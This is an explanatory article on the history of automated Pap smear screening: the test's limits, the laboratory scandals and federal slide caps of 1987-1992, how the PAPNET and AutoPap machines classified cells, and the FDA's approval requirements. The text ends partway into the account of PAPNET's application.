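# Automated Pap smear screening: the rise and fall of an early medical use of neural networks

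## What is a Pap smear, and why did laboratories want a machine to read it?

Automated Pap smear screening uses a computer to search slides of cervical cells for signs of cancer. The Pap smear, or Pap test, is a sample of cells from the cervix, the neck of the womb, which a laboratory stains on a glass slide and examines under a microscope. For most of the test's history, people did all the screening. In the 1990s two American companies won approval for machines that did part of it. PAPNET used neural networks (programs that learn to classify images from examples), and AutoPap scored each slide with a classification algorithm. By 1999 the maker of PAPNET was bankrupt and the maker of AutoPap had merged with a rival.

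The test is named after George Papanicolaou, who noticed cancer cells in vaginal smears in about 1924 while studying the hormones of the menstrual cycle. It is useful because cervical cancer develops slowly. Infection with certain types of human papillomavirus (HPV) causes nearly all cases, and *False Negative Results in Cervical Cancer Screening* (Macios and Nowakowski, 2022) puts the interval between infection and invasive cancer at 10 to 12 years or more in the great majority of cases. During that time, a doctor can find and remove precancerous tissue. The smear became routine in the United States without a randomized trial to show that it worked, but the fall in disease was large enough to persuade most experts. In January 1999, the US Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR) reported that new cases and deaths had each dropped by more than 40% since 1973, and attributed most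 of the decline to screening.

### From the cervix to the report

A doctor or nurse turns a spatula or small brush firmly against the cervix to collect cells from its outer surface, the canal, and the transformation zone, where the two linings meet. They press both sides of the instrument onto a slide and quickly fix the cells with alcohol or a spray, since air-drying distorts them. The laboratory then stains the slide, and a cytotechnologist, who has a year or two of specialized schooling, does the first examination, called primary screening. The cytotechnologist marks anything suspicious in ink and passes those slides to a pathologist for diagnosis. Most slides that the cytotechnologist reads as normal are not examined again, so usually no one else can catch a mistake made at this stage.

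Screening is hard, tedious work. In *The Papanicolaou Test for Cervical Cancer Detection* (1989), the pathologist Leopold Koss wrote that a slide holds 50,000 to 300,000 cells and that searching them carefully takes at least five minutes. At that rate, one person could read at most 90 slides in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, but Koss thought few people could keep that up. He preferred a limit of about 50 cases a day, or 12,000 a year, though he admitted that this figure was anecdotal. American women were having over 50 million Pap tests a year, according to the FDA's *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994). At Koss's preferred pace, reading them would take more than 4,000 people working full time.

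About 2 million of those 50 million tests, or 4%, came back abnormal, and an abnormal slide may contain very few abnormal cells. Mark Rutenberg, co-inventor of PAPNET, described the job as finding as few as 10 bad cells among 300,000. He was selling the machine and describing a hard case, but the smears that people miss often do contain few abnormal cells. In one analysis that Macios and Nowakowski cite, 34 of 43 missed smears had fewer than 100 abnormal cells, compared with 5 of 45 smears that the laboratory had correctly read as abnormal.

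Papanicolaou reported results in five numbered classes, from normal (I) to cancer (IV and V). Laboratories attached different meanings to the middle classes, and in 1988 a meeting in Bethesda, Maryland, produced the vocabulary that later studies of the machines used. This vocabulary sorts abnormal squamous cells, the flat cells of the cervix's outer surface, by seriousness. Pathologists grade biopsies, which are pieces of tissue rather than loose cells, on a parallel scale called cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN).

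| Report on the smear | Meaning | Corresponding biopsy finding |
|---|---|---|
| ASCUS | Atypical squamous cells of undetermined significance | None in particular |
| LSIL | Low-grade lesion: cell changes from HPV, or mild abnormality | CIN1 |
| HSIL | High-grade lesion: moderate or severe abnormality | CIN2 or CIN3 |
| Carcinoma | Invasive cancer | Cancer |

CIN1 usually goes away by itself. Doctors usually treat CIN2 and CIN3. Researchers write CIN2+ for a biopsy finding of CIN2 or worse. A woman with a worrying smear has a colposcopy, an examination of the cervix under magnification, during which the doctor can take a biopsy.

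Even with the categories, experts often disagreed about how to classify a slide. When several experts read nearly 5,000 slides for a large American trial of ASCUS and LSIL management, their agreement had a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A machine that disagrees with a laboratory's report is therefore not necessarily wrong.

### Two kinds of miss

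A test's sensitivity is the share of women with disease whom it flags, and its specificity is the share of healthy women whom it clears. If 50 of 1,000 women have a precancerous lesion and the smear flags 35 of them, its sensitivity is 70%. The other 15 are false negatives, women who have a lesion but get a normal report. If the smear clears 931 of the 950 healthy women, its specificity is 98%. In a country that does 50 million tests a year, mostly on healthy women, a drop of one percentage point in specificity would give nearly half a million more women a false alarm each year.

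Measuring either quantity requires a reference standard, a finding the study treats as true. The FDA ranked the woman's eventual clinical outcome first, followed by biopsy, then colposcopy with further sampling. It ranked a blinded rereading of the slide by experts last, but accepted it in studies of devices that read conventional smears. Rereading is by far the cheapest of the four, though it cannot reveal a lesion whose cells never reached the slide.

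Published estimates of the smear's sensitivity range from about 30% to 87%, by Macios and Nowakowski's count, and estimates of its specificity from 86% to 100%. In *New Tests for Cervical Cancer Screening*, a 2001 review, Nuovo, Melnikow and Howell noted that only three of 84 studies had guarded adequately against bias, and that these three found sensitivities of 56%, 53% and 29%. One common bias arises when doctors perform biopsies mainly on women with abnormal smears. Lesions in women with normal smears then go uncounted, and the test looks more sensitive than it is.

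A false negative can arise in two ways. In a sampling error, no abnormal cells reach the slide, because the instrument missed the lesion or the cells stayed stuck to the spatula. In a detection error, the cells are on the slide, but the reader overlooks or misjudges them. AHCPR attributed about two thirds of false negatives to sampling error and one third to detection error.

That split limits what any rereading machine can do. Of the 15 false negatives in the example, 10 would be sampling errors and 5 detection errors. A machine that reread every slide called normal, and never made a mistake, would find only the 5 detection errors. Sensitivity would rise from 70% (35 of 50) to 80% (40 of 50), and 10 women would still receive a wrong report. In general, perfect rereading raises a sensitivity of *S* to *S* + (1 − *S*)/3. A machine that catches half of the detection errors removes only a sixth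 of the false negatives.

The one-third figure is uncertain, and the ceiling could be much higher or lower depending on the laboratory and the reviewers. In one pooled analysis that Macios and Nowakowski cite, reviewers reexamined 655 slides reported as normal and reclassified 340 (52%) as abnormal. Three other studies found between 53% and 61%, while some put the share of misread slides as low as 5% to 15%.

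Abnormal smears that screeners miss also account for only some of the cancers that screening fails to prevent. Nuovo and colleagues reproduced an estimate that, of the roughly 12,560 American women who developed cervical cancer each year, half had never had a smear, 10% had not had one recently, and 10% had not been properly followed up after an abnormal result. Errors in sampling and interpretation accounted for the remaining 30%, or about 3,770 women. If a third of those were detection errors, perfect rereading could have helped some 1,260 women a year, one in ten of the total.

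The rival remedy, liquid-based cytology, addressed the larger share. The doctor rinses the instrument in a vial of preservative instead of wiping it on a slide. The laboratory filters or spins the fluid to remove blood and mucus, then deposits a thin, even layer of cells on the glass. More of the sample comes off the instrument, the cells overlap less, and the leftover fluid can be used for an HPV test. A person still has to read the slide. The method cost more than a conventional smear, and the evidence that it finds more disease is mixed. Macios and Nowakowski list some studies that found it more sensitive and others that found no difference.

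### The pressures of 1987 to 1992

Specialists had published warnings about missed smears for years, but these had little public effect until November 2, 1987, when the *Wall Street Journal* put the subject on its front page. The headline from that month, quoted in *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010), was "Cut-rate Pap mills process slides using screeners with incentive to rush." Walt Bogdanich of the *Journal* won a 1988 Pulitzer Prize for his series on faulty testing by medical laboratories. Koss drew on the newspaper's reporting to argue that many laboratories ignored sensible workloads, that modest pay pushed cytotechnologists into second jobs, and that this moonlighting defeated the legal limit California had already set. According to a summary by IRE, an association of investigative journalists, a *Journal* article on "laboratory sweatshops" found that about one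 in four cases of cancer went undetected. Koss cited research that makes such a figure plausible, including a study in which screeners missed at least 28% of precancerous lesions.

That same year, the Washington television station WRC-TV also covered laboratory errors that led people to believe wrongly that they were free of cancer. Its program, *Deadly Mistakes*, won a Peabody Award.

The economics of the test encouraged laboratories to read smears quickly. The Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*, from April 1990, described laboratories that charged doctors as little as $1 a smear, taking a loss to win their orders for more expensive tests. Patients typically paid $20 to $50. In states such as California, doctors could mark up the laboratory's price and keep the difference, which gave them a reason to look for the cheapest laboratory. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist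 whom Paxton interviewed, recalled cytotechnologists who were paid by the slide or had quotas of more than 200 slides a day. Two hundred slides in eight hours leaves 2.4 minutes for each, about half of Koss's minimum.

It was harder to show that speed caused the misses than the outrage suggested. Koss knew of a single study, published only as a meeting abstract. A cytotechnologist, Andrew Ricci, sorted 4,184 cases at no more than two minutes a smear, and colleagues then rescreened them all at normal speed. The cases he flagged included 17 precancerous lesions of the cervix, but he passed as normal three significant squamous abnormalities and two cancers of the womb lining. Missing three of about twenty cervical cases is respectable at that pace, but the study tested only one screener, and he was exceptionally gifted.

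Regulators had meanwhile begun to act against individual laboratories. The *Los Angeles Times* listed nine that the federal government had dropped from its payment programs between February 1988 and April 1990, mostly over misread smears. California closed the country's largest Pap smear laboratory, Central Pathology Services in Tarzana, after a survey team found an error rate of 21%. National Cancer Screening Laboratories in Fullerton shut down after inspectors concluded that it had misread 19% of a sample of slides. The newspaper gave the industry's average error rate as 5%. These rates depend heavily on which slides the inspectors chose and what they counted as an error. They show that some laboratories were much worse than others, but they don't measure how many women received wrong results from each one.

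Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments on October 31, 1988. The law covered virtually every laboratory that tests human specimens and set separate standards for reading cell samples, including a cap on how many slides one person could examine in a day. Some accounts give the cap as 80 slides and others as 100 because the government changed it.

The first version of the limit appeared in the Federal Register (1990) on March 14, in a rule that took general effect on September 10 of that year. It allowed 120 slides in 24 hours, of which no more than 80 could be first readings and the rest had to be rechecks and other quality control. The second version, summarized in the CDC's *Regulations for Implementing the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988* (1992), replaced it from September 1, 1992, with a single maximum of 100 slides of any kind over no less than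 eight hours, which works out at 4.8 minutes a slide. Certain liquid-based slides, with cells on half or less of the available area, counted as half a slide each. The 100-slide limit was still the federal rule for unaided reading in 2010. The number 80 remained in state rules, including California's, and the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026) includes it in draft standards for New York.

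Neither number came from an experiment, and Moriarty later said that officials had fixed the limits "without any scientific backing." Most people who commented on the 1990 rule suggested a limit between 80 and 100 slides. Most of the pathologists wanted no federal limit and would have let each laboratory's supervisor decide. Cytotechnologists replied that they were reading too many slides because supervisors already did decide.

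The cap made an existing labor shortage worse. Koss had warned that the profession was losing people to burnout, that its schools had lost federal support, and that an immediate cut to 50 slides a day at the big laboratories would leave the country acutely short of readers. The actual limit was looser, but readers' salaries around Los Angeles still rose from about $20,000 to as much as $50,000 in two years, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, and the price of a smear rose too.

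The same rules added to the work. A second person had to reread at least 10% of the slides that each cytotechnologist had called normal, including some from women at high risk. When a serious lesion turned up, laboratories also had to pull the patient's normal slides from the previous five years. Laboratories licensed to handle specimens across state lines already had to meet the 10% requirement, which Koss thought was a very poor form of quality control. The arithmetic supports his view. A random tenth of the normal slides contains, on average, a tenth of the detection errors. If those errors are a third of all false negatives, even flawless rescreening of that tenth recovers only one false negative in thirty. Rereading every normal slide would recover up to ten times as many, but because 96% of slides were normal, it would nearly double the work of a profession that could not fill its posts.

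A machine that could do the second reading, or pick out the tenth of slides most worth a second look, would ease both problems. The government's 1990 slide limit also allowed for such machines. It applied only to people working "without any device or instrument that assists in locating or identifying cells," and officials promised to reconsider the limit as such devices appeared. Dorothy Rosenthal, head of cytology at UCLA Medical Center, told the *Los Angeles Times* that laboratories were close to signing contracts for machines that were not yet ready.

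## How did PAPNET and AutoPap search a slide?

Engineers began trying to build a machine that could read Pap smears in the 1950s, about a decade after doctors adopted the test. As a cell turns cancerous, its nucleus grows larger and more irregular, the cytoplasm around it shrinks, and the chromatin, the stained material inside the nucleus, becomes coarse and patchy. A camera and a computer can measure all of these changes, but a smear also contains blood, mucus and clumps of overlapping cells, and the early machines could not tell these from disease.

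### The machines that failed

The Cytoanalyzer, an American project, measured the size of each nucleus and its optical density (how much light it blocked). Bengtsson and Malm (2014), in *Screening for Cervical Cancer Using Automated Analysis of PAP-Smears*, put its resolution at 5 micrometers. A nucleus is about 10 micrometers across, so the machine recorded each one as a patch roughly two dots wide. It could separate large nuclei from small ones, but it could not tell a large nucleus from a clump of blood cells, a strand of mucus or two overlapping normal cells. Every smear contains some of these, so the Cytoanalyzer flagged every smear as suspicious, and the project ended in the early 1960s. A British machine of the late 1960s, which measured only the size of the nucleus, failed for the same reason.

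A smear may hold 100,000 cells of the relevant types, of which 10 or 20 are abnormal. A program that wrongly flags 1% of normal cells will raise about 1,000 false alarms per slide, and the few real detections would be lost among them. Bengtsson and Malm point out that it is better to miss most of the abnormal cells in exchange for very few false alarms. A program that misses 80% of them will still find two to four on average, which is enough if it flags fewer than 0.001% of the normal cells, or about one per slide. But it could also miss every abnormal cell on a slide. If it misses each cell independently, the chance of this is 11% (0.8 to the tenth power) with 10 abnormal cells and about 1% with 20.

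Uneven staining made the measurements unreliable. The first programs treated anything darker than a fixed level as a nucleus. Stain varies from slide to slide and thickness varies within a slide, so a level that outlines nuclei correctly in one place will include cytoplasm, or miss the nucleus, in another. Overlapping cells have a similar effect, because two layers block more light than one. *The impact of digital imaging in the field of cytopathology* adds that cells distorted by air-drying caused persistent problems for the machines from 1950 to 1990. An experienced cytotechnologist allows for all this by comparing a cell with its neighbors.

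Later systems measured more than the Cytoanalyzer did. TICAS, the Taxonomic Intra-Cellular Analytic System of the mid-1960s, was a research tool for identifying individual cells. CYBEST, which Toshiba developed in Japan, measured the area and density of the nucleus, the area of the cytoplasm, and the ratio between nucleus and cytoplasm. Its resolution was about one micrometer, five times finer than the Cytoanalyzer's. Its engineers knew that the shape of the nucleus and the pattern of its chromatin were also informative, but their automatic focus was too unreliable for them to measure these features. CYBEST went through four prototypes in 15 years and did well in large Japanese field trials, but it never became a product.

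An American system of the 1970s, BioPEPR, added the texture of the nucleus to a similar list. According to *Towards Artificial Intelligence Applications in Next Generation Cytopathology*, the system raised an alarm when it classed at least 2% of the cells on a slide as abnormal. On a slide of 100,000 cells that would be 2,000, so a few dozen abnormal cells could not have triggered the alarm on their own.

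LEYTAS and several other systems of the early 1980s used features much like CYBEST's, with sharper images and better focus. The reported accuracy of some was within the range of human screeners. By then the main obstacle was cost, since automated microscopes and fast computers were still too expensive for the systems to be economical. Nearly all of these projects had also attempted the hardest version of the task, declaring a share of slides normal without anyone looking at them. By the late 1980s computers could store and display pictures good enough for a person to judge, which made an easier division of labor between computer and person possible.

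### PAPNET

Mark Rutenberg filed the first PAPNET patent in April 1988 for his company, Neuromedical Systems, of New York State. In the patent, *Neural network based automated cytological specimen classification system and method*, he blamed the failures of earlier systems on their reliance on explicit rules and conventional pattern recognition. A cytotechnologist combines many features into a single impression, he argued, and nobody can write down the complete rules for this. A neural network doesn't need the rules, because it learns from examples. Rutenberg's argument was good, but he somewhat overstated the network's role. In his own design, conventional measurements did most of the filtering, and the network received only what was left.

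A second patent, *Automated cytological specimen classification system and method*, filed in October 1989, describes a working prototype. A robotic arm of the kind chip factories use to handle silicon wafers lifts a slide from a cassette by suction and sets it on a motorized stage. The stage rests on about 500 pounds of granite to damp vibration. A scanner reads the slide's bar code. The microscope first passes over the slide with a low-power (5×) lens to map where the cells are and how to focus on them. It then switches to a 20× lens, and a color video camera photographs each area that contains cells.

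The first classifier works on a black-and-white version of each photograph. It first removes layers of pixels from the edge of every dark object, an operation called erosion, until anything smaller than the smallest known abnormal nucleus disappears. It then adds layers back to the remaining objects, stopping before they touch, which separates overlapping cells. Next it adds up the darkness of the pixels in each object, a quantity called integrated optical density, and discards objects whose total is too low or too high for an abnormal nucleus. These are essentially the Cytoanalyzer's two measurements, size and density, made on better pictures. Like the Cytoanalyzer, the classifier also mistakes things such as clumps of white blood cells and mucus for abnormal nuclei.

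The neural network's job was to remove those. Its input was a square of 24 by 24 pixels centered on the suspect nucleus, or 576 numbers. The network had three layers: the inputs, a hidden layer and an output. Each unit after the inputs multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a function *f*:

*y* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ)

The *x*'s are the incoming numbers and the *w*'s are the weights, which store everything the network has learned. A network without the hidden layer can handle only problems in which similar inputs require similar outputs, but one with a large enough hidden layer can, in principle, match any pattern to any answer.

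The company trained the network by backpropagation, then a recent method, on several hundred cells that people had already classified. The target output was 0.1 for a benign cell and 0.9 for a precancerous or cancerous one. After each cell, the program measured the gap between the output and the target, then worked backward through the layers, adjusting the weights to reduce the gap. A new cell would then get an output between 0.1 and 0.9, and the closer it was to 0.9, the more the cell resembled the abnormal examples.

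The first classifier, a simpler program than the network, also helped by finding each nucleus and centering it. Networks of the time could read the handwritten digits of a zip code well but had difficulty finding the zip code on an envelope.

In tests of the prototype, no truly abnormal cell scored below 0.75. The designers set the cutoff at 0.65 to leave a margin, and the network still removed over 80% of the benign objects that reached it. The patent follows two imaginary slides through the stages:

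| Objects remaining | Healthy slide | Slide with 50 abnormal cells |
|---|---|---|
| On the slide | 100,000 | about 100,000 |
| After the size and density filter | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| After the neural network | 200 | 250 |
| After a person has looked at them | 0 | 50 |

The simple filter removed 99% of the objects, and the network removed four fifths of the rest. Without the network, a person would have had to look at 1,000 pictures for every healthy slide, too many to be practical.

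The second column assumes that all 50 abnormal cells survive every stage, but the evidence for this is weak. The patent doesn't give the number of abnormal cells in the test. Even if there had been 300, missing none of them would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to 1%. Several hundred examples is also a small training set for a network with 576 inputs. Even a hidden layer of ten units would need more than 5,700 weights, enough for a network to memorize its examples instead of learning what they have in common. The patent reports no test on cells from other laboratories, which would show whether this had happened. The network also couldn't recover an abnormal cell that the first filter had discarded.

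Neuromedical Systems appears never to have published the size, weights or training set of the network it eventually sold. The 1988 patent gives dimensions of 2,500 inputs and 625 hidden units, but only to illustrate speed. A network of that size has about 1.5 million connections. Rutenberg calculated that a circuit board handling 10 million connections a second would process 1,500 suspect objects in under four minutes, for a total of six minutes a slide. He thought a careful person needed 15 minutes. The second patent lowered the estimate for a careful person to about six minutes, which removed the machine's speed advantage. Mango (1994), in *Computer-Assisted Cervical-Cancer Screening Using Neural Networks*, described the later commercial system and said that recent advances in neural networks had made it possible to analyze the complicated scenes on an ordinary smear.

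#### From a cutoff to a ranking

With a fixed cutoff, the number of pictures varies from slide to slide. Rutenberg and Hall claimed a different rule in a Canadian patent with a 1990 priority date, also called *Automated Cytological Specimen Classification System and Method*. The machine ranks the objects and displays at least a set number of the highest ranked, even if the slide has no abnormal cells. The version of about 1990 stored the top 64 pictures, and the commercial machine stored 128.

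The ranking gave the reviewer a predictable amount of work, but it also meant that PAPNET never classified a slide as normal. It showed the most suspicious pictures it could find, and a person decided whether any of them mattered. The weakness of this design was that benign objects could crowd out abnormal cells. By the prototype's figures, about 200 benign objects on a typical slide score above 0.65, so if the machine keeps only 64 pictures, a few abnormal cells have to outrank most of those objects to be seen. Doubling the number to 128 made this easier but gave the reviewer more pictures to check. One clearly abnormal cell among the 128 was enough, because the reviewer could then go back to the slide and look for others.

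#### The trip to the scanning center

The prototype did everything in one place, but in the commercial service, a laboratory shipped its slides to a scanning center run by Neuromedical Systems. The center scanned them, recorded the images on magnetic tape, and sent the slides and tape back. The laboratory needed only a review station with a monitor and didn't have to buy or maintain a scanner. But it had to send its only copy of each specimen by courier and wait for the slides and tape to come back before it could finish the recheck.

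Back at the laboratory, a cytotechnologist looked through the pictures of each slide. In the prototype, these were 128-by-128-pixel color images centered on the suspect nucleus. If nothing looked wrong, the slide kept its normal report. If something did, the cytotechnologist used the coordinates the machine had recorded to find the cell under a microscope and examine it in its surroundings. A pathologist made the final diagnosis of anything that still looked abnormal.

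Chang and Blank, writing for the cancer information site OncoLink, summarized a study of 5,478 smears that a laboratory had read as normal. Reviewers confirmed 71% as normal from the pictures alone and sent the other 29%, about 1,590 slides, back to the microscope. Of these, 1,166 went back because the reviewers saw no definite cells from the cervical canal. Such cells show that the doctor sampled the transformation zone, where most cervical cancers start. The remaining slides, roughly 420 or 8% of the total, went back for other reasons, presumably mostly because a picture looked suspicious.

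### AutoPap

NeoPath, a company near Seattle, built a machine that gave the laboratory a score instead of pictures. *Cytological slide scoring apparatus* (Lee, Wilhelm and colleagues, 1999) describes the AutoPap 300 QC, the version for rechecking slides. NeoPath first filed the patent application in 1994.

Like PAPNET, AutoPap scanned each slide twice. The first scan, at 4×, divided the slide into small fields and ranked them separately by the likelihood of isolated abnormal cells and of cell groups worth analyzing. It skipped blank areas, air bubbles, the edges of the coverslip, and sheets of cells too thick to analyze. The second scan, at 20×, photographed the selected fields in order of priority. A flashing light froze each image while the slide kept moving, a technique pioneered in CYBEST, and up to 15 processors analyzed the images in parallel. Bengtsson and Malm warn that in any two-scan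 design, if the low-power scan regularly misses some kind of abnormality, the high-power scan cannot find it.

At high power, AutoPap ran separate analyses for different arrangements of cells. One examined single cells with a clearly visible nucleus and classed each object as normal, potentially abnormal, or an artifact. The other two handled the overlapping cells that the Cytoanalyzer had been unable to deal with: one examined groups of nuclei, and the other examined groups so thick that the nuclei ran together. For each object, the machine measured features such as size, shape, density, texture and surroundings. Bengtsson and Malm count as many as 68 features. PAPNET's network, by contrast, took in raw pixels and had to learn which aspects of them were useful.

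AutoPap then combined the results from the whole slide into a few scores. The main one, the QC score, estimated how likely the slide was to contain an abnormality. A laboratory reread the slides that scored above a threshold, which it set according to how many slides it was willing to reread. Other scores estimated whether the slide had enough cells and whether it included cells from the cervical canal. Many of the slides in the OncoLink summary were reexamined under the microscope to check for these canal cells.

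Another score dealt with the old problem of poor staining. AutoPap compared each slide's stain and other properties with the range in its training slides. If the training slides had measured between 3 and 4 on some scale of staining, for instance, a slide that measured 2 was unsuitable. The machine then withheld its other scores and reported the reason. A person had to read that slide unaided, which was a much more modest solution than designing the machine to read unusual slides, but probably a safer one. NeoPath aimed for no more than 5% of slides to be unsuitable in a laboratory whose preparation methods fell within the machine's design limits.

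#### Was AutoPap a neural network?

Bengtsson and Malm write that AutoPap, like PAPNET, used neural network classifiers, but NeoPath's patents give little support for this. Lee and colleagues describe statistical pattern recognition, with the classifiers arranged as a decision tree, where the answer to each question about an object determines the next question. Another NeoPath patent, *Apparatus for automated identification of thick cell groupings on a biological specimen*, describes thresholds on individual features and trees built from Fisher's linear discriminant, a statistical method from the 1930s.

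Fisher's method also multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. It chooses the weights that best separate two classes, by making this ratio as large as possible:

(*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average scores of two classes, such as abnormal and normal cell groups, and *s*₁² and *s*₂² measure how widely the scores vary within each class. A single unit of a neural network computes the same kind of weighted sum, but a network feeds many such sums into a further layer, while NeoPath's engineers arranged theirs in a tree that a person could inspect.

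The patents cover the 1994 version of AutoPap, and some part of a later machine may have used a neural network. But on this evidence the common description of AutoPap as "algorithmic" is fair, and CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves NeoPath's AutoPap Primary Pap Smear Screening* reports that the later machine used two "slide classification algorithms."

AutoPap also learned from examples, so programmers did not write all of its rules by hand. Engineers trained a first classifier on cells that cytotechnologists had labeled. They ran it on real slides, collected the objects it got wrong, and trained a second classifier on those mistakes. They repeated this until the results were good enough or they accepted the remaining errors as a limit of the system. They ran the same slides through the machine several times so that the classifiers would learn to tolerate small variations in the equipment. Finally,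 they used slides with known diagnoses to train the program that turned all the cell results into a score. Both companies therefore depended on the quality of their training slides and of the human labels on them.

### Random and ranked rechecks

Regulators first approved both machines for rechecking slides that people had read as normal. The machines had to find more abnormal slides than the required recheck of a random 10%. Suppose a laboratory has read 10,000 slides as normal, but 100 of them contain abnormal cells. A random 10% will include about 10 of those 100. Based on figures from the late 1990s, a machine that ranked the slides and selected the top 10% to 15% should catch 70 to 80.

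| Method | Slides reread | Abnormal slides among them | Slides reread for each abnormal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 1,000 | about 10 | 100 |
| Top-ranked 10% to 15% | 1,000 to 1,500 | 70 to 80 | about 13 to 21 |
| Every slide | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

At Koss's minimum of five minutes a slide, the random recheck takes 83 hours. The ranked recheck takes 83 to 125 hours and includes seven or eight times as many of the laboratory's mistakes.

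The second reader can also miss the lesion, as one trained person already has on these slides. If the second reader recognizes 60% of the abnormal slides, the random recheck corrects 6 errors and the ranked recheck corrects 42 to 48.

The example also shows how AutoPap could be useful when the Cytoanalyzer was not. Of the 1,000 to 1,500 slides AutoPap selects, at least 920 are normal. It can wrongly flag between 9% and 14% of the healthy slides and still be far better than chance, whereas the Cytoanalyzer flagged all of them. Measurement had improved a great deal since the 1950s, but NeoPath had also found a task in which a machine could make many mistakes and still be useful.

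PAPNET is harder to compare this way because it didn't choose among slides. The laboratory sent all the slides it wanted to recheck, and someone looked at 128 pictures from each one. For 10,000 slides, that means 1.28 million pictures, and each minute spent per slide adds 167 hours of work. If reviewers returned slides to the microscope as often as in the OncoLink summary, they would also have to reexamine about 2,900 of them, or roughly 770 if they ignored missing canal cells. This work gave every slide some kind of second look from a person, while the 20 to 30 abnormal slides that AutoPap scored below the threshold got none.

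### The reader's part

Mango (1997), in *Clinical Validation of Interactive Cytologic Screening*, described PAPNET in a subtitle as "automating the search, not the interpretation." Users no longer had to search the slide themselves and could spend the time judging cells the machine had found. But judging them was harder in some respects than at the microscope, because each picture showed a cell with only a little of its surroundings. A cytotechnologist normally relies on the rest of the slide to decide whether a dark nucleus is unusual or just heavily stained.

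Neuromedical Systems expected its pictures to reduce fatigue. People miss more abnormal cells when they have to look at many normal ones. In the patent's example of a slide with 50 abnormal cells, the machine cuts the ratio of normal to abnormal objects from 2,000:1 to 4:1. This shortens the search within a slide, but in a recheck of 10,000 slides with 100 errors, the reviewer still has to stay alert through 99 sets of harmless pictures for each set that might contain a lesion.

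AutoPap left the cytotechnologist's routine almost unchanged. The reader still searched the whole slide under the microscope. The machine had examined thousands of cells, but it ordinarily didn't show the reader which ones had raised the score. A reader who found nothing couldn't tell whether the machine had reacted to a lesion or to debris. In the example above, 92% or more of the selected slides would be normal, so debris or another harmless cause would nearly always be the likelier explanation, which gave a tired reader a good reason to stop looking.

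## What did the FDA require, and what did it approve?

Neither company could sell its machine to American laboratories until the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it. No similar machine was on the market yet, so both needed premarket approval, the agency's strictest review for medical devices. The maker has to show that its device is safe and effective. A panel of outside experts then reviews the evidence and votes, and the FDA makes the decision. It usually follows the panel's advice but doesn't have to.

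Pap smears are difficult to test a machine on. In its guidance to manufacturers, dated July 25, 1994, the FDA pointed out that there are no animal models, and no standard cells that a laboratory could run as a control alongside each patient's slide. A doctor who wants a second sample has to wait four to six weeks for the surface of the cervix to grow back.

### What counted as evidence

The FDA ranked expert rereading of the slide last among reference standards, below clinical outcome, biopsy and colposcopy, but the stronger standards had practical drawbacks. A woman's eventual health shows whether a test was right and whether it helped her, but waiting for it takes years. A biopsy is quicker, but it can miss a lesion if the doctor takes tissue from the wrong place, and biopsying large numbers of women with normal smears is impractical.

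The FDA said that it might require new and unproven devices to show an effect on illness and deaths. It let the makers of machines that read ordinary smears rely on rereading slides instead. The arithmetic supports that decision. If misread slides lead to about 1,260 cancers a year among 50 million smears, there is one such cancer for every 40,000 smears. A trial that expected just 50 of these cancers in its comparison group would need two million women in that group alone, and years of follow-up.

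Because of this compromise, a successful study would not show whether the extra abnormal slides came from women with real lesions, or whether finding those lesions sooner helped anyone. Most low-grade changes go away untreated, and a woman who has a smear every year gets several more chances before a slow-growing lesion becomes dangerous. A false alarm can lead to a colposcopy a woman didn't need. The evidence was weakest for ASCUS, the category of doubtful cells, because experts often disagreed about which slides belonged in it.

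Because so much depended on rereading the slides, the FDA set strict rules for it. Each cytotechnologist and pathologist had to work without knowing the conclusions of the machine or the other readers. They had to record their own diagnoses before meeting to settle disagreements, and nobody could break the blinding code until all the data had been collected. Otherwise, a pathologist who knew that a machine had flagged a slide might search it for longer and be more likely to call a doubtful cell abnormal.

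A company also had to test the model it meant to sell at three to five sites in different regions, only one of which could be its own. The sites had to include populations with high and low rates of disease, and each needed enough slides for its results to stand alone. The FDA wanted data on fatigue to judge how many slides a person could safely review with the device in a day. It warned that "black box" devices, which give people little chance to intervene, might need extra studies to show that the software could handle the full range of slides. It added that poor planning was the most common reason applications failed, and was almost impossible to fix once a study was over.

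The FDA preferred prospective studies, which enroll patients one after another during a set period. Retrospective studies, which use slides from a laboratory's files, are much cheaper and can include hundreds of smears from women who later turned out to have cancer. But success on such a collection doesn't show how a machine would do on an ordinary day's slides, nearly all of which are normal. The FDA allowed retrospective studies of machines that read conventional smears but said it would treat them only as feasibility studies.

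The FDA suggested a statistical test that sorted slides into negative, ASCUS, and LSIL or worse, and compared the machine's totals with those of ordinary reading. If the totals differed, the company repeated the comparison twice, once counting ASCUS as negative and once as positive. But totals can mislead. If two methods each call 40 of 1,000 slides LSIL or worse, their totals match even if they picked entirely different slides. If one calls 50 and the other 40, the first may have found ten more lesions or raised ten more false alarms. A company that knew the women's true condition could tell which by comparing sensitivity and specificity. If it didn't know, the FDA accepted a comparison of the proportions of slides called LSIL or worse, and telling a better test from one that raised more false alarms depended entirely on the quality of the expert rereading.

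The companies made three main applications in the years that followed:

| Machine and use | Application received | Panel's advice | FDA approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPNET, extra check of smears already reported as negative | September 21, 1994 | Approve (August 7, 1995) | November 8, 1995 |
| AutoPap, choice of which normal slides to recheck | February 24, 1995 | Approve (August 8, 1995) | September 29, 1995 |
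| AutoPap, primary screening | June 6, 1996 | Refuse (September 27, 1996), then approve with conditions (January 28, 1998) | May 5, 1998 |

### PAPNET as an extra check

Neuromedical Systems applied eight weeks after the date on the guidance. *Neuromedical Systems, Inc* (1994), a notice of the filing in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet, described a trial that ten laboratories had carried out over 18 months on 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients. The company must therefore have designed the trial well before that version of the guidance appeared.

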